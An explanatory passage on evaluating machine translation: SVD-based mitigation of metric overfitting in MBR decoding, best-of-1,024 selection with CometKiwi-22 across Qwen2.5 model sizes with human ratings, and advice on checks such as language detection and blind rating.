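In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the bias of a single metric. They start from the table of scores that MBR decoding produces, with a row for each candidate and a column for each stand-in reference. They assume that real agreement about the candidates forms a simple pattern across the table, while the metric's errors appear as irregular scores.

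Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits a table M into patterns ordered by strength:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u₁ contains one number per candidate, v₁ contains one number per stand-in reference, and σ₁ is the strength of the first pattern. The program standardizes the scores, keeps only the first k patterns, and selects the candidate with the highest average in the simplified table. With k = 1, this replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to references that follow the main pattern.

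The main experiment used 256 candidates for each English sentence from a small translation model, M2M100, and measured the quality of the German translations.

| Selection | BLEURT | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without MBR | 53.76 | 75.11 | 50.45 | 23.17 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 61.12 | 77.15 | 50.36 | 21.79 |
| MBR with BLEURT, first pattern only | 60.11 | 77.27 | 50.57 | 22.35 |

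Keeping only the first pattern lowered BLEURT by one point and recovered about two-fifths of the loss in BLEU. On average, the metrics not used for selection rose by 0.21 standard deviations. Selecting with COMET raised the other metrics by only 0.01 standard deviations on average, and selecting with BLEU made the other metrics worse at every value of k that Soetedjo and colleagues tried. They had no human ratings, so it is unclear whether readers would notice an improvement.

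The method can remove irregular errors but probably not consistent ones. The German hotel review that BLEURT scored highly against every reference would have high scores across its entire row, and the program would keep them as part of the main pattern.

### What a sound report contains

Tan and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on seven language pairs, using CometKiwi-22 to choose from up to 1,024 candidate translations. They followed good practice by using CometKiwi-22 only for selection and measuring the results with BLEU, chrF++ and four other learned metrics. One weakness is that two of those learned metrics, xCOMET and COMET-22, are closely related to CometKiwi-22, so BLEU and chrF++ were the more independent check.

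Four bilingual annotators also rated English-to-Japanese translations of 50 segments for each model size. The human reference translations scored 73.5.

| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

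These ratings are much better evidence of improvement than scores from another learned metric would be, especially for the smaller models. The gains for the two largest models are less certain. If the differences between paired ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference over 50 segments would have a standard error of about 4 points. A report should therefore give the uncertainty as well as the average.

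Raters should also not know which system produced each translation. Tan and colleagues do not say whether their raters did. In WALAR's human comparison, the two translations appeared in random order, a simple safeguard.

Human ratings for one language pair are weak evidence about another. In English to Icelandic, scores on all the learned metrics rose as the number of candidates grew, while chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest. For example, with a single candidate, the translation of an English passage about the oversight of jails was garbled Icelandic, and CometKiwi-22 scored it 0.30. The best-scoring of 1,024 candidates was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80.

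A language detector would have caught this output. Evaluations should report the share of translations in the wrong language and the length of translations relative to the source, which takes very little work. They should report both for each language pair, because an average over all seven could hide the Icelandic failure.

Comparing metric scores on individual translations helps to choose which ones a bilingual rater should read. In an experiment by Pombal and colleagues, COMET and chrF disagreed on about a third of the translations. The rater is most likely to find out from these whether the tuned metric rewarded better wording or a mistake. The rater also needs a random sample of the rest, because metrics can agree on a bad translation and the disputed cases alone would not give a fair estimate of the system's overall quality.
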